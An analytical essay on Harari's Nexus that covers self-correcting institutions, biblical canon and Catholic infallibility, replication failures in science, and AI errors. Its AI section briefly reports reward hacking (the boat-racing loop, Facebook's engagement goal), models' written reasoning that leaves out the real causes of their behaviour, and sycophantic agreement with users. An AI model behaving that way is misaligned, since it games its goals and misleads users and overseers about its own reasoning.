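# Yuval Noah Harari on infallibility, self-correcting institutions and AI

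## Nexus and the idea of a self-correcting mechanism

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who trained as a medievalist and whose popular books, including *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, have sold more than 50 million copies. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that humans gain enormous power by cooperating in large networks, but that the way they build those networks inclines them to use the power unwisely. He recommends institutions that find and fix their own mistakes, and extends the recommendation to AI systems and the companies that build them.

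The basic unit of Harari's argument is the information network, his term for a group of people, documents and machines connected by the information they exchange. Churches, states and companies are all examples.

### Information as connection

Harari thinks information always connects things but doesn't always describe them, although people usually think of it as a description, accurate or not. In July 1969 some 600 million people watched two astronauts walk on the moon, and the accurate pictures gave them a shared pride. A video denying the landing can connect the people who believe it in much the same way, through shared anger at the establishment and pride in having seen through it. DNA connects trillions of cells into a zebra without describing anything, so nobody would ask whether it was true.

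The Bible is the example that matters most for the rest of the book. Harari holds that it is badly wrong about the origins of humanity and the causes of epidemics, and that these errors did not stop it from connecting billions of people.

He sets this account against what he calls the naive view of information, which holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. He also rejects the opposite, "populist" view that information is only a weapon and talk of truth only a cover for ambition. Harari holds that truth exists and that some people connect with others by telling it, but that doing so takes a special effort that most people who produce information do not make.

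Interviewed by Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari gave three reasons for thinking that a flood of information favours fiction. The first is that truth takes more work to establish. A historian of Rome may spend ten years learning Latin and Greek and still have to work out whether an inscription by Augustus is propaganda, while a novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated. The Roman Republic fell for many reasons, whereas "loose morals" is a simple explanation. Finally, truth is often painful. Harari says that an Israeli politician who told voters the whole truth about the conflict with the Palestinians would certainly lose the election, and that the same goes for politicians in other countries. He concludes that truth is "bound to lose" in an open competition unless societies pay for universities,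 newspapers and courts to do the expensive work of establishing it.

"Bound" is too strong. The argument shows that falsehoods are easier to produce and often more pleasant to hear, but that isn't enough reason to expect people to believe them on every subject. Where mistakes quickly cause the reader trouble, as with a train timetable or a recipe, accurate information does well without much help. Harari draws his examples from national history and religion, where a believer can be wrong for a lifetime with little personal harm. The argument is convincing for those subjects, which are also the ones large institutions depend on.

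### Truth and order

Harari argues that although fiction connects people well, a network needs both truth and order, where order means that its members keep working together. His example is the atom bomb. A government that ignores physics will build a bomb that does not explode. But a physicist who knows all the relevant facts cannot build one alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to design the reactor and the centrifuges, and farmers to feed everyone. In *Information has no essential link to truth*, a set of reader's notes on the book, Wink (2025) puts the number of people involved in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, at 130,000.

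Harari says someone has to give all these people a story to get them to work together, and for this purpose the facts are "not so crucial". According to the same notes, he argues that a bomb built on false physics fails, while an ideology built on falsehood may still be powerful. He adds that the people who understand order usually command the people who know the truth. In Iran, nuclear physicists take orders from experts in Shiite theology, and in the Soviet Union they took them from Communist ideologues.

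The example supports less than Harari claims, because he uses "fiction" in two senses. Talking to Gardels, he lists it with delusions, illusions and lies. But on a New York Times podcast two years after the book, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), he defined a fiction more mildly, as something people invented, not given by God or the laws of physics. The US Constitution and money are both fictions in this second sense. Neither is a lie, and the Constitution took the delegates in Philadelphia a whole summer of work. The workers of the Manhattan Project were paid, their country was at war, and they had reason to fear that Germany might get the bomb first. Most of them did not know what they were making. Their case shows that a huge project needs shared rules and a shared purpose, but not that it needs falsehoods.

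Correcting errors can weaken an institution. If its members obey because they believe its story, each mistake the leaders admit gives members a reason to wonder what else is wrong and gives rivals an argument. Harari accepts this. He writes that strong self-correction can "destabilise the network from within", and he told Klein that an absolute commitment to truth is a spiritual practice but a very difficult political programme. The damage should depend on which sort of fiction the institution rests on. Leaders who have told people a falsehood have much more to lose from an honest review than leaders who have only asked people to keep to an agreement, because an agreement's terms can be revised.

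Klein argued that when citizens of a liberal democracy keep debating what their country did wrong, they may lose the national story that held them together, and then lose to movements that govern badly but tell a better story. Harari called this "a central problem of liberalism", but replied that rigid stories also hold societies together poorly. In the Thirty Years' War, Protestants and Catholics slaughtered each other over small differences in how they interpreted what he called the religion of love, whereas almost no one in Germany now cares whether a candidate for chancellor is Protestant or Catholic. This is a fair answer to anyone nostalgic for religious unity, but it does not show that self-correcting societies hold together better than the alternatives, and Harari does not quite say that they do.

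### Strong and weak self-correction

A self-correcting mechanism is a rule or practice by which an institution finds, admits and fixes its own errors. Harari's usual examples are independent courts and peer-reviewed journals. Finding, admitting and fixing are all required, so a ministry that discovers a fault in its own work but hides the report has not corrected itself.

A self-correcting mechanism is strong if the institution looks for its own errors and rewards the people who expose them. An institution weakens the mechanism when it hides its errors or blames them on individuals, such as a bad official or a sinful priest, so that it never appears to have been wrong itself. A good practical test is how the institution treats people who report its errors.

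To claim infallibility is to claim that a text, person, institution or machine cannot be wrong, at least on certain matters. Anyone who accepts such a claim has no reason to want a mechanism for correcting errors on those matters. Harari made this connection in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, before *Nexus* appeared. In Fridman's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari says that the Nazis considered Hitler infallible and Soviet Communists thought the same of the party, so both saw no need for independent courts, a free press or an opposition. Liberal democracy starts from the premise that everybody is fallible. Harari adds that a single newspaper or court could also make terrible mistakes, so a society needs several, each able to catch the others' errors.

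Harari's prologue to *Nexus* suggests that institutions can last without strong self-correction. Judged by longevity, spread and power, he writes, the Catholic Church has been perhaps the most successful institution in history, "despite – or perhaps because of" its weak self-correction. He also considers Nazism and Stalinism among the strongest networks humans ever created, and thinks nothing preordained them to collapse. By contrast, Johnson (2025), in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, reads the book as saying that institutions with strong self-correction last longer, and treats the ability to adapt as the key to longevity.

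So Harari cannot base his case for self-correction on the survival of institutions, and he mostly bases it on harm instead. An institution can survive its errors for centuries while other people suffer from them, as the victims of the European witch hunts did. The amount of harm depends on how much power the institution has. Near the end of the book, in a sentence Johnson quotes, Harari concludes that "as a network becomes more powerful, its self-correcting mechanisms become more vital". A reader who accepts this has a reason to worry about powerful AI even if weak self-correction has often served institutions well.

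### The Ten Commandments and the US Constitution

Harari's favourite illustration compares two founding texts. He used it with Fridman in 2023, in *Nexus*, and again with Klein in 2026.

The Ten Commandments begin with God saying, "I am the Lord your God." The tenth forbids people to covet a neighbour's belongings, among which it lists slaves ("servants" in many English Bibles). Harari reads the commandment as accepting slavery and objecting only to envy of another man's slaves. He told Fridman that no eleventh commandment explains how to amend the other ten. He could have added that in Deuteronomy Moses tells the Israelites not to add to God's commands or take anything away from them.

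The US Constitution of 1787 allowed slavery, but Article V lets later generations amend the text. Two thirds of both houses of Congress may propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures may call a convention to propose one, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. Americans used this procedure in 1865 to abolish slavery with the Thirteenth Amendment. Harari ties the procedure to the Constitution's opening words, "We the People". He argues that people who admit they wrote the rules can also admit they may have written them badly. He compares the Constitution to football, whose rules everyone knows to be human inventions and whose governing bodies occasionally change them.

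This is also his answer to the conflict between truth and order. He distinguishes fictions from lies, and says that people should ideally know they are using fictions to maintain their society. Citizens can be loyal to a constitution while knowing that human beings made it up, and they can remain loyal after changing a clause.

Whether a text can be amended depends less on who wrote it than the pair of texts suggests. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has human authors, yet it puts some of its principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment. A divine author makes amendment harder to justify but does not rule it out. The leaders of the Mormon church, who claim divine guidance, can change doctrine by announcing a new revelation, as they did in 1978 to open the priesthood to Black men.

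Slavery is also an awkward example of Article V's success. Until 1808, the article forbade any amendment letting Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1860, fifteen of the thirty-three states allowed slavery, far more than the quarter that could block ratification. The Thirteenth Amendment came seventy-eight years after the Constitution was drafted, and only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The amendment procedure gave Americans a lawful way to record abolition and make it permanent, but it did not create the political will for abolition, and for decades the high threshold for ratification protected slavery. By Harari's own standard, the Constitution of 1787 had a real mechanism of correction, but it was weak on this question.

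### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than *Nexus*. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Peirce compared several ways of settling opinion and preferred science to authority, because scientists let something outside their own thinking decide. In a lecture of 1898, he said that every kind of inquiry can correct itself if people carry it far enough. Karl Popper applied a similar idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, and he valued democracy chiefly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. The journalist Jonathan Rauch combined these ideas in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021), which treats science, journalism and the courts as one system with two rules,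 that nobody gets the final say and that nobody has personal authority over what is true. Johnson, who has reviewed both books, finds that Rauch and Harari argue for essentially the same thing.

Harari's distinctive emphasis is on the drawbacks of correction, though even this has precedents. Peirce conceded that organised faiths had lasted longer than almost anything else people had made, and Popper wrote at length about the strain that an open society puts on its members. Harari's larger contribution is to compare churches, scientific disciplines, dictatorships and computer networks by how they deal with their own mistakes. He argues that the more powerful a network is, the more it needs a way to do so. He extends the comparison from scripture to AI because he thinks the process by which people came to treat the Bible as infallible offers "valuable insight" into present-day claims that AI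 is infallible.

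## Holy books and churches compared with science and democracy

### From a holy book to its interpreters

Harari traces the belief in an infallible Bible to a reasonable distrust of other people. He writes that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have typically described humans as untrustworthy, hungry for power and in need of divine help to reach the truth. If any prophet or priest may be lying, it makes sense to look for an authority that isn't human. A book seems suitable because its words stay the same whoever reads them.

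But people have to decide what goes into a religion's canon, the fixed list of texts it accepts as holy. Early Christians read many gospels, letters and visions of the end of the world. The oldest surviving list that matches the 27 books of today's New Testament is in a letter that Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, wrote in 367. Harari points out that there would be no Bible if church bureaucrats hadn't selected, edited and distributed its stories.

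*The Incredulity of Yuval Noah Harari* (Watts, 2025), a hostile article by the head of a Christian ministry, describes one of Harari's examples. The church accepted the First Letter to Timothy, which forbids women to teach, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, whose heroine preaches and baptises herself. Harari blames this choice for centuries of mistreatment of women. In an earlier interview, Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*, he said that in many countries only boys could go to school, supposedly by the law of God or nature, and that people changed the rule once they realised that other people had made it up.

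Watts replies that the church never seriously considered the Acts of Paul and Thecla. He says it wanted texts with a firm link to the apostles, and was so cautious that early lists left out James, Jude and Revelation, which it later accepted. He has some support from the Christian writer Tertullian, who reported around the year 200 that a church elder had lost his post after confessing to making up the Acts of Paul, which included Thecla's story. But Watts goes too far in saying that no text outside the New Testament was a serious candidate. Codex Sinaiticus, one of the oldest surviving Bibles, includes two books that no church now prints in the New Testament.

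First Timothy is a bigger problem for him. Most critical scholars think that someone wrote it in Paul's name after his death, in which case it fails the church's own test for much the same reason as the Acts of Paul. No church is going to remove it from the Bible. Protestant reformers stopped treating seven Old Testament books as scripture only after breaking with Rome. Harari's argument needs only that fallible people made the original choice and left their successors no procedure for changing it, even if that choice was neither arbitrary nor corrupt.

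A fixed text also needs interpreters. The Torah forbids work on the sabbath without fully defining work, so rabbis supplied a definition, and later rabbis had to apply it to things their predecessors had never seen. Watts mentions two of Harari's examples, tearing toilet paper and pressing a lift button. According to Johnson's summary of the book, the rabbis ended up interpreting one another as well as the Bible. The Talmud even tells of rabbis overruling a voice from heaven. They are arguing over whether an oven is ritually pure, and the voice sides with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority rules against Eliezer.

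The story fits Harari's claim that power passes to the interpreters, but it also shows that interpreters can correct each other. The rabbis argued openly and took votes. The Mishnah, the first major collection of rabbinic law, preserves minority opinions partly so that a later court can adopt them. This is a fairly good self-correcting mechanism for interpretations, but the rabbis could not use it to conclude that the Torah itself was wrong.

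### What the Catholic Church admits

Harari thinks the interpreters gained much more power in Christianity. The Catholic theologian Zsupan-Jerome (2025), who reviewed *Nexus*, quotes him as saying that belief in a "supposedly infallible superhuman technology like the New Testament" produced a powerful but fallible Church that allowed nobody to question its views. Harari adds that this Church can't admit mistakes as an institution and apologises for its members instead.

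Catholics have made the same complaint. An essay of about 1999 in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal accused Rome of blaming sin and error on individuals and "never on the church itself". In 1994 Pope John Paul II called on the Church to acknowledge past intolerance and even violence "in the service of truth", but he attributed them to its "sons and daughters". In 1998 Cardinal Edward Cassidy defended a Vatican statement on the Holocaust by explaining that Rome called the Church's members sinful, not the Church itself. In his 1992 speech on Galileo, the pope had likewise attributed the error to the theologians of the time.

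Harari is careless with the word "infallible", though. Catholic Journal's *The Befuddling Concept of Infallibility* (2022) explains that the First Vatican Council of 1870 claimed infallibility for the pope only when he speaks officially on faith or morals, and credited it to divine guidance, not to any perfection of his own. Popes have clearly used this power once since then, in 1950, when Pius XII declared that Mary had gone up to heaven body and soul. Canon law requires Catholics to treat a teaching as fallible unless its infallible status is clear, and the writer in Commonweal calls the number of infallible teachings "infinitesimally small". Zsupan-Jerome objects that Harari stretches the term well beyond normal Catholic use by applying it to the Bible and the whole Church.

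She is right about the doctrine, but this makes the Church's reluctance to admit error harder to explain. If almost everything the Church teaches is fallible, popes could have admitted plenty of errors without giving up infallibility. Religious liberty was an obvious opportunity to do so. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that people are free to follow whichever religion they judge to be true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. The council conceded that Catholics had sometimes behaved in ways contrary to the gospel, but not that earlier popes had taught something false, and it presented the change as a development of doctrine. The American cardinal Avery Dulles, whom Levering quotes in the journal *Communio*, held that the Church can express its teaching differently in different ages but can't disavow its doctrinal commitments.

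Zsupan-Jerome's counterexample is the liturgy, which the Church has reformed many times. These reforms show that the Church can change, and Harari gives it too little credit for that. But the Church is much better at fixing errors than at admitting them. Bishops could replace the Latin Mass with one in local languages without anyone having to call the Latin one a mistake.

The best evidence against Harari is two statements from national churches, both in the Commonweal essay. In 1995 the German bishops said that the guilt of the Nazi years had "a church dimension" and described their failure as that of a whole church community. In 1997 the French bishops confessed that church leaders had been silent while France persecuted its Jews, and called this a failing of the church of France. These statements show that Catholic institutions can admit fault as institutions, so "seldom does" would be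 more accurate than Harari's "cannot", at least for Rome.

### Why printing did not help

Harari argues that the printing press did not necessarily lead people to the truth, even though it let far more of them read texts and compare rival arguments. His example is *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters by the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer. In 1485 Kramer tried to convict several women in Innsbruck, but the local bishop stopped the trial and told him to leave. Kramer then wrote his book, which appeared in about 1486 and told readers that witches stole men's penises. According to Shortform, a site that publishes book summaries, he falsely presented his theory of a satanic conspiracy as the position of the Church.

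The bishop had corrected Kramer's error in Innsbruck, but the press let Kramer reach thousands of readers the bishop could not. The story was lurid and sold well, and printers had no reason to check it. Judges who believed it tortured suspects until they confessed and named others, so every trial produced what looked like fresh evidence. Watts reports that Harari estimates 40,000 to 50,000 people died.

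Harari treats the witch hunts as a failure of self-correction, but one of the best corrections came from the Spanish Inquisition. In 1610 its judges at Logroño had six people burned for witchcraft. One of the judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, then travelled through the region, took about 1,800 confessions and checked what he could against physical evidence. He reported that he had found no real act of witchcraft. His superiors in Madrid accepted most of his advice in 1614, and the Inquisition almost entirely stopped executing witches, while many German courts, both Protestant and Catholic, continued the executions for decades. A central office that reviewed local verdicts did more good here than a free market in books. But the Inquisition kept Salazar's reports in its archive, where judges in other countries could not read them.

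### How science corrects itself

Scientists publish their methods and results so that strangers can check them. Reviewers look for mistakes before publication, and rivals keep looking afterwards. A rival who overturns an accepted result can build a career on it. Harari stresses that this work is collective. He criticises populists who tell people to trust only their own research, because no individual could collect climate data from the whole world and from past centuries.

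The discovery of quasicrystals shows the process working nearly at its best. In an ordinary crystal, the atoms form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. It can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth or a tenth, for the same reason that regular pentagons can't cover a floor without gaps. On 8 April 1982, the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman examined an alloy of aluminium and manganese and wrote "10fold???" in his notebook, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011). The alloy had a symmetry that ordinary crystals can't have, and its pattern never repeated.

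In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, a memoir of the discovery, Shechtman (2013) recalls that his group leader at the US National Bureau of Standards called him a disgrace and asked him to leave the group. A physics journal rejected his paper within two weeks. Another published a shorter version in November 1984, and within days researchers around the world were phoning to say they had seen the same thing. One of the reviewers, the physicist Paul Steinhardt, had recognised the result as an example of something theorists had already imagined. NIST, as the bureau is now called, notes that Steinhardt published his own paper on the subject five weeks after Shechtman's.

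Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, told a conference that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Other crystallographers insisted on X-ray evidence, which required larger crystals. When Shechtman showed it to them in 1987, they accepted it, and in 1992 their international union changed its definition of a crystal. Pauling never changed his mind, but he couldn't stop anyone else from repeating the experiment. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

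He also tells of a student who had photographed the same pattern earlier but kept quiet, because reporting it would have meant two more years of research. The rewards for overturning accepted ideas are large but uncertain and slow to arrive, and nobody knows how many others have decided, like the student, not to report a finding.

Psychiatry took longer to correct a more harmful error. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which experts read the personality tests of 30 gay and 30 straight men and couldn't tell which were which. The association still kept the diagnosis in its next edition. Its board voted to remove it only in December 1973, after gay activists had spent three years disrupting its meetings. Opponents then forced a referendum,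 in which 58% of the members who voted supported the board. The evidence mattered, but it had been available for sixteen years, and the pressure to act on it came largely from people outside the profession. The American Psychoanalytic Association, a separate body, didn't apologize until 2019.

*The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a post on the blog Philosophics, argues that Harari overestimates how quickly and how well self-correcting mechanisms work, and neglects money, power and self-interest. The psychiatric case supports the first criticism, and the tobacco industry's conduct supports the second. The industry spent decades paying for research meant to make the harm of smoking look uncertain.

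### How often scientists catch their errors

Famous corrections can't show how many errors nobody has caught. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argued that correction depends on replication, in which other researchers retest a claim with new evidence. Science corrects itself when a good replication refutes a false result. But a biased replication may confirm a false result or wrongly refute a true one, and if nobody tries to replicate a false result, the error stays in the literature. Ioannidis thought such uncorrected errors might make up most of the evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology.

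He didn't accept computers and aeroplanes as proof that all is well. The number of correct results can grow every year while their share falls, if wrong results grow faster. Journals also don't always welcome the people who find the mistakes. In 2011 a leading psychology journal printed experiments by Daryl Bem that supposedly showed people sensing future events. The statistician Gelman (2014) complained that it then refused to publish failed replications. It did refuse the first team that tried, but in 2012 it printed seven failed attempts by another team.

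In 2015 the psychologist Brian Nosek and about 270 colleagues published the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, but only 36% of the replications did. The replicators judged that 39% of the replications matched the original, which is the figure in The New York Times (2026).

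Tyner and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields ranging from economics to education. Reviewers checked the plans in advance, and the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. About 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers were replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

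Failed replications don't show that half of social science is false, because a replication can also fail if it is badly designed or the world has changed. If a 2009 study used Barack Obama as its example of a president, it isn't obvious whether a new version should use Obama or his successor. The team also selected only positive findings, some of which would shrink in a second test because luck had helped them in the first. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success.

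The same project, funded by the US military research agency DARPA and involving 865 researchers, looked at whether outsiders could check the original calculations. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Checkers got precisely the same results for 77% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, and for 11% of those whose data had to be rebuilt from public sources. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing, so newer papers may do better.

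Harari's defenders can reply that these embarrassing numbers exist because scientists looked for them and one of the world's most prestigious journals printed them. This is a good reply about finding and admitting errors, but not about fixing them. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that after a study failed to replicate, only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that rewards novelty and "discourages error correction". By Harari's definition, much of social science in the 2010s had weak self-correction, so he shouldn't treat "science" as a single example of strong self-correction.

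### Elections, courts and a free press

Harari compares dictatorships and democracies by how information moves through them. He told Gardels that in a dictatorship all information is supposed to flow to one centre, which makes all the decisions, while in a democracy much of it passes between companies, associations and individuals without reaching the government. He attributes the failure of the Soviet economy partly to this centralisation, because officials in Moscow had more information than they could process and nobody could correct them.

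Elections are the simplest way for a democracy to correct itself. Voters give a party power for a few years on the condition that it gives the power back. But once in office, the party may be able to ignore that condition. If it controls the courts, nobody can enforce the election law, and if it controls the media, most voters won't hear about the cheating. Harari gives Russia and Venezuela as examples, and says that dictators usually keep elections as a façade and an "authoritarian ritual". He therefore considers elections insufficient. Voters also need journalists to tell them what the government has done wrong, and both need judges whom the government can't dismiss.

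Famine provides some of the best evidence that the combination works. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a major famine. Between 1959 and 1961 tens of millions of people starved in China, where local officials had exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. India was also very poor, but it has had no comparable famine since independence. However, Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. Famine makes headlines and can bring down a government, but chronic hunger rarely does either, and Indian voters and newspapers put up with it for decades.

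### What happens to the people who find errors

Harari's claims are more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes only that weak self-correction "sometimes" leads to calamities, and he accepts that strong self-correction has drawbacks. Those drawbacks are smaller for scientists than for bishops or politicians. When crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal, nobody's marriage or citizenship depended on the old one. A church that announces it has been wrong about marriage for centuries takes a much greater risk, so it is a little unfair to judge churches by the standards of science.

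The contrast is most convincing as a claim about how institutions treat the people who report their mistakes. In 1970 the Swiss theologian Hans Küng published a book questioning papal infallibility, and in 1979 the Vatican withdrew his licence to teach as a Catholic theologian. Ioannidis became famous for arguing that most published research findings are false, and he did so as a professor of medicine at leading universities. Scientists can be just as intolerant as cardinals, as Shechtman's group leader was. But John Cahn, another senior researcher at the same bureau, urged Shechtman to investigate the material, and after one journal rejected his paper, Shechtman could send it to others. Küng kept a university post outside the Catholic faculty, but he could not appeal to another authority of equal standing to the Vatican.

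## Why AI makes errors and why people may trust it anyway

In Chapter 8 of *Nexus*, "Fallible: The Network Is Often Wrong", Harari applies his earlier argument about churches and states to computers. He argues that AI systems make mistakes, that people are giving them power over other people, and that many users will be tempted to treat them as infallible. The argument depends on the errors being serious and on people acting on them, since a system could be wrong fairly often and do little harm if everyone checked its answers carefully.

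Harari thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it can act. In an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), he said that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas a drone with AI could choose which building to hit. An error in a printed book has no effect until a reader acts on it, but a program that ranks posts or approves loans can act on its own errors thousands of times before anyone checks.

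### A badly chosen goal

Harari's main example is Facebook. The company wanted people to spend more time on the site, so it gave its algorithms the goal of increasing "engagement". He told Gardels that nobody at Facebook meant to spread hatred, but the algorithms learned that hate, fear and greed hold people's attention. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want and not just the goal it was given. Wink lists a more harmless case from the book, in which researchers in 2016 rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game and it learned to go round in a loop collecting them.

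The harm in Myanmar was much worse. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" the hatred that led up to the campaign. In a passage of *Nexus* reprinted in the newsletter Monday Morning Memo, he describes a Buddhist abbot, Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Another monk, Wirathu, preached against Muslims. Harari calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" in the contest for attention between such men, because they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead.

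Facebook was one of many contributors to the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes calls for violence in officers' speeches, Buddhist temples, YouTube videos and anonymous Bluetooth messages, though she adds that only Facebook was on every phone. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, reports that Myanmar's government sent military officials to Russia to learn online propaganda. The army had also driven out huge numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. Johnson thinks the case is an outlier and isn't sure how much humans influenced the algorithms.

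"Kingmakers" is therefore too strong. Nobody knows how much less violence there would have been without the recommendations. But Harari needs only the weaker claim that the goal made a bad situation worse without anyone at the company intending it, and the evidence supports that. Facebook's attempts at correction were also poor. Wink notes that Pwint Htun, a Burmese technology expert, warned in July 2014 that people were using Facebook in Myanmar as extremists had used radio in Rwanda. Facebook later banned *kalar*, a slur for Muslims, but its filter also deleted posts about chairs because the Burmese word for chair contains the same syllables. The ban targeted vocabulary and left the algorithms optimizing for engagement.

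### Biased data and invented categories

A system with a sensible goal can also learn the wrong lesson from its data. Amazon used ten years of past job applications, most of them from men, to train a program to rate applicants. The program learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. The program had correctly identified a pattern in the company's past hiring and recommended continuing it.

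Harari's third source of error is the category that a system invents and then imposes on people. He worries about a social credit system, which would score everyone for good behaviour and treat those with the lowest scores as a distinct kind of person. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a low score. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and misses a payment, so her score falls again. The data now seem to confirm her original low score, much as confessions under torture seemed to confirm that witches existed.

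Robinson's claim in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* that China already enforces such a system is an exaggeration. Chinese courts blacklist people who ignore their judgments, and some cities have experimented with scores, but no single national score covers every citizen. A better example from the book is the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin police arrested in 2013 in a car that had been used in a shooting. The judge who sentenced him considered a risk score from a program called COMPAS, whose maker kept the formula secret. Loomis could dispute his criminal record but couldn't examine how the program had weighed it.

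### A book that can answer back

A holy book needs human interpreters, which is how rabbis and priests gained their power. Harari contrasts this with AI, which can do the interpreting itself. A user can ask what an answer means, raise an objection and get a reply. At Davos in January 2026, according to The Christian Post, he said no human can remember every word in every Jewish book but an AI easily can. He asked what happens to a religion of the book when its greatest expert is an AI.

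The comparison is good, but it understates the role of human interpreters. Engineers choose what a model learns from and write instructions for how it should answer, so they have some of the influence that church councils once had over the canon, though users don't see them using it. A user can also put the same question to a rival company's model, just as a believer who doubts one rabbi can go to another.

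Harari's comparison of AI with scripture helps show a further problem, which is that a model's explanation of its own answer may also be wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research showing that models' written reasoning can omit the actual causes of their behaviour, and that models tend to agree with their users. A persistent user can often get a chatbot to change its answer, which no reader can do with the text of Leviticus. A chatbot that explains itself fluently and agrees with its user could be harder to correct than a book, because the user comes away feeling that she has checked the answer.

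### One AI at the centre

Harari told Gardels about a "prominent hypothesis" that AI will favour dictatorships. Information overwhelmed the Soviet planners. On this hypothesis, though, AI improves with more data, so a central system that failed with human officials might succeed with computers.

Harari replies that the computers will still make mistakes. Sooner or later this "Leninist AI" will make a terrible one, and no court, newspaper or opposition will exist to correct it. He also warns dictators that powerful subordinates killed or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, whereas no emperor fell to a democratic revolution. An AI that controls everything the ruler sees would be a very powerful subordinate, and Robinson observes that a ruler can't send an AI to the gulag.

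This doesn't prove that such a regime must collapse. Harari doesn't think Stalinism was bound to collapse, and when Gardels asked whether China was bound to lose to the democracies, he said that nothing was settled. A dictator could also keep some correction inside the regime by running several AI systems and comparing their advice, or by testing a policy in one province first. Harari's argument is strongest against a ruler who relies on one system and punishes anyone who questions it. Even that ruler may stay in power for decades while other people suffer from the errors.

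### How often leading models are wrong

The best models of late 2026 know far more than any person, but some are bad at admitting what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In late October 2026, it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

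When Astra lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declines to answer. This doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Right and wrong answers look alike to users, since a guess is usually worded as confidently as a fact.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. They arranged the prompts in families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

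Some of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time has only about an 89% chance of doing that, if its errors are independent. The researchers also chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the results are weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary use. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a user who only types text would see fewer of them. Still, for a hospital or bank that runs the same system thousands of times a day, how often the model is right on every try should matter more than how often it is right on a single try.

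### Whether people follow wrong advice

Overreliance means following a machine's wrong advice when the person could have noticed the error. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested for it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let people consult a chatbot secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it. When it was wrong, they scored about 15 points lower. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

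Even experts can be misled by AI's errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could look at advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but the doctors knew that chatbots make mistakes.

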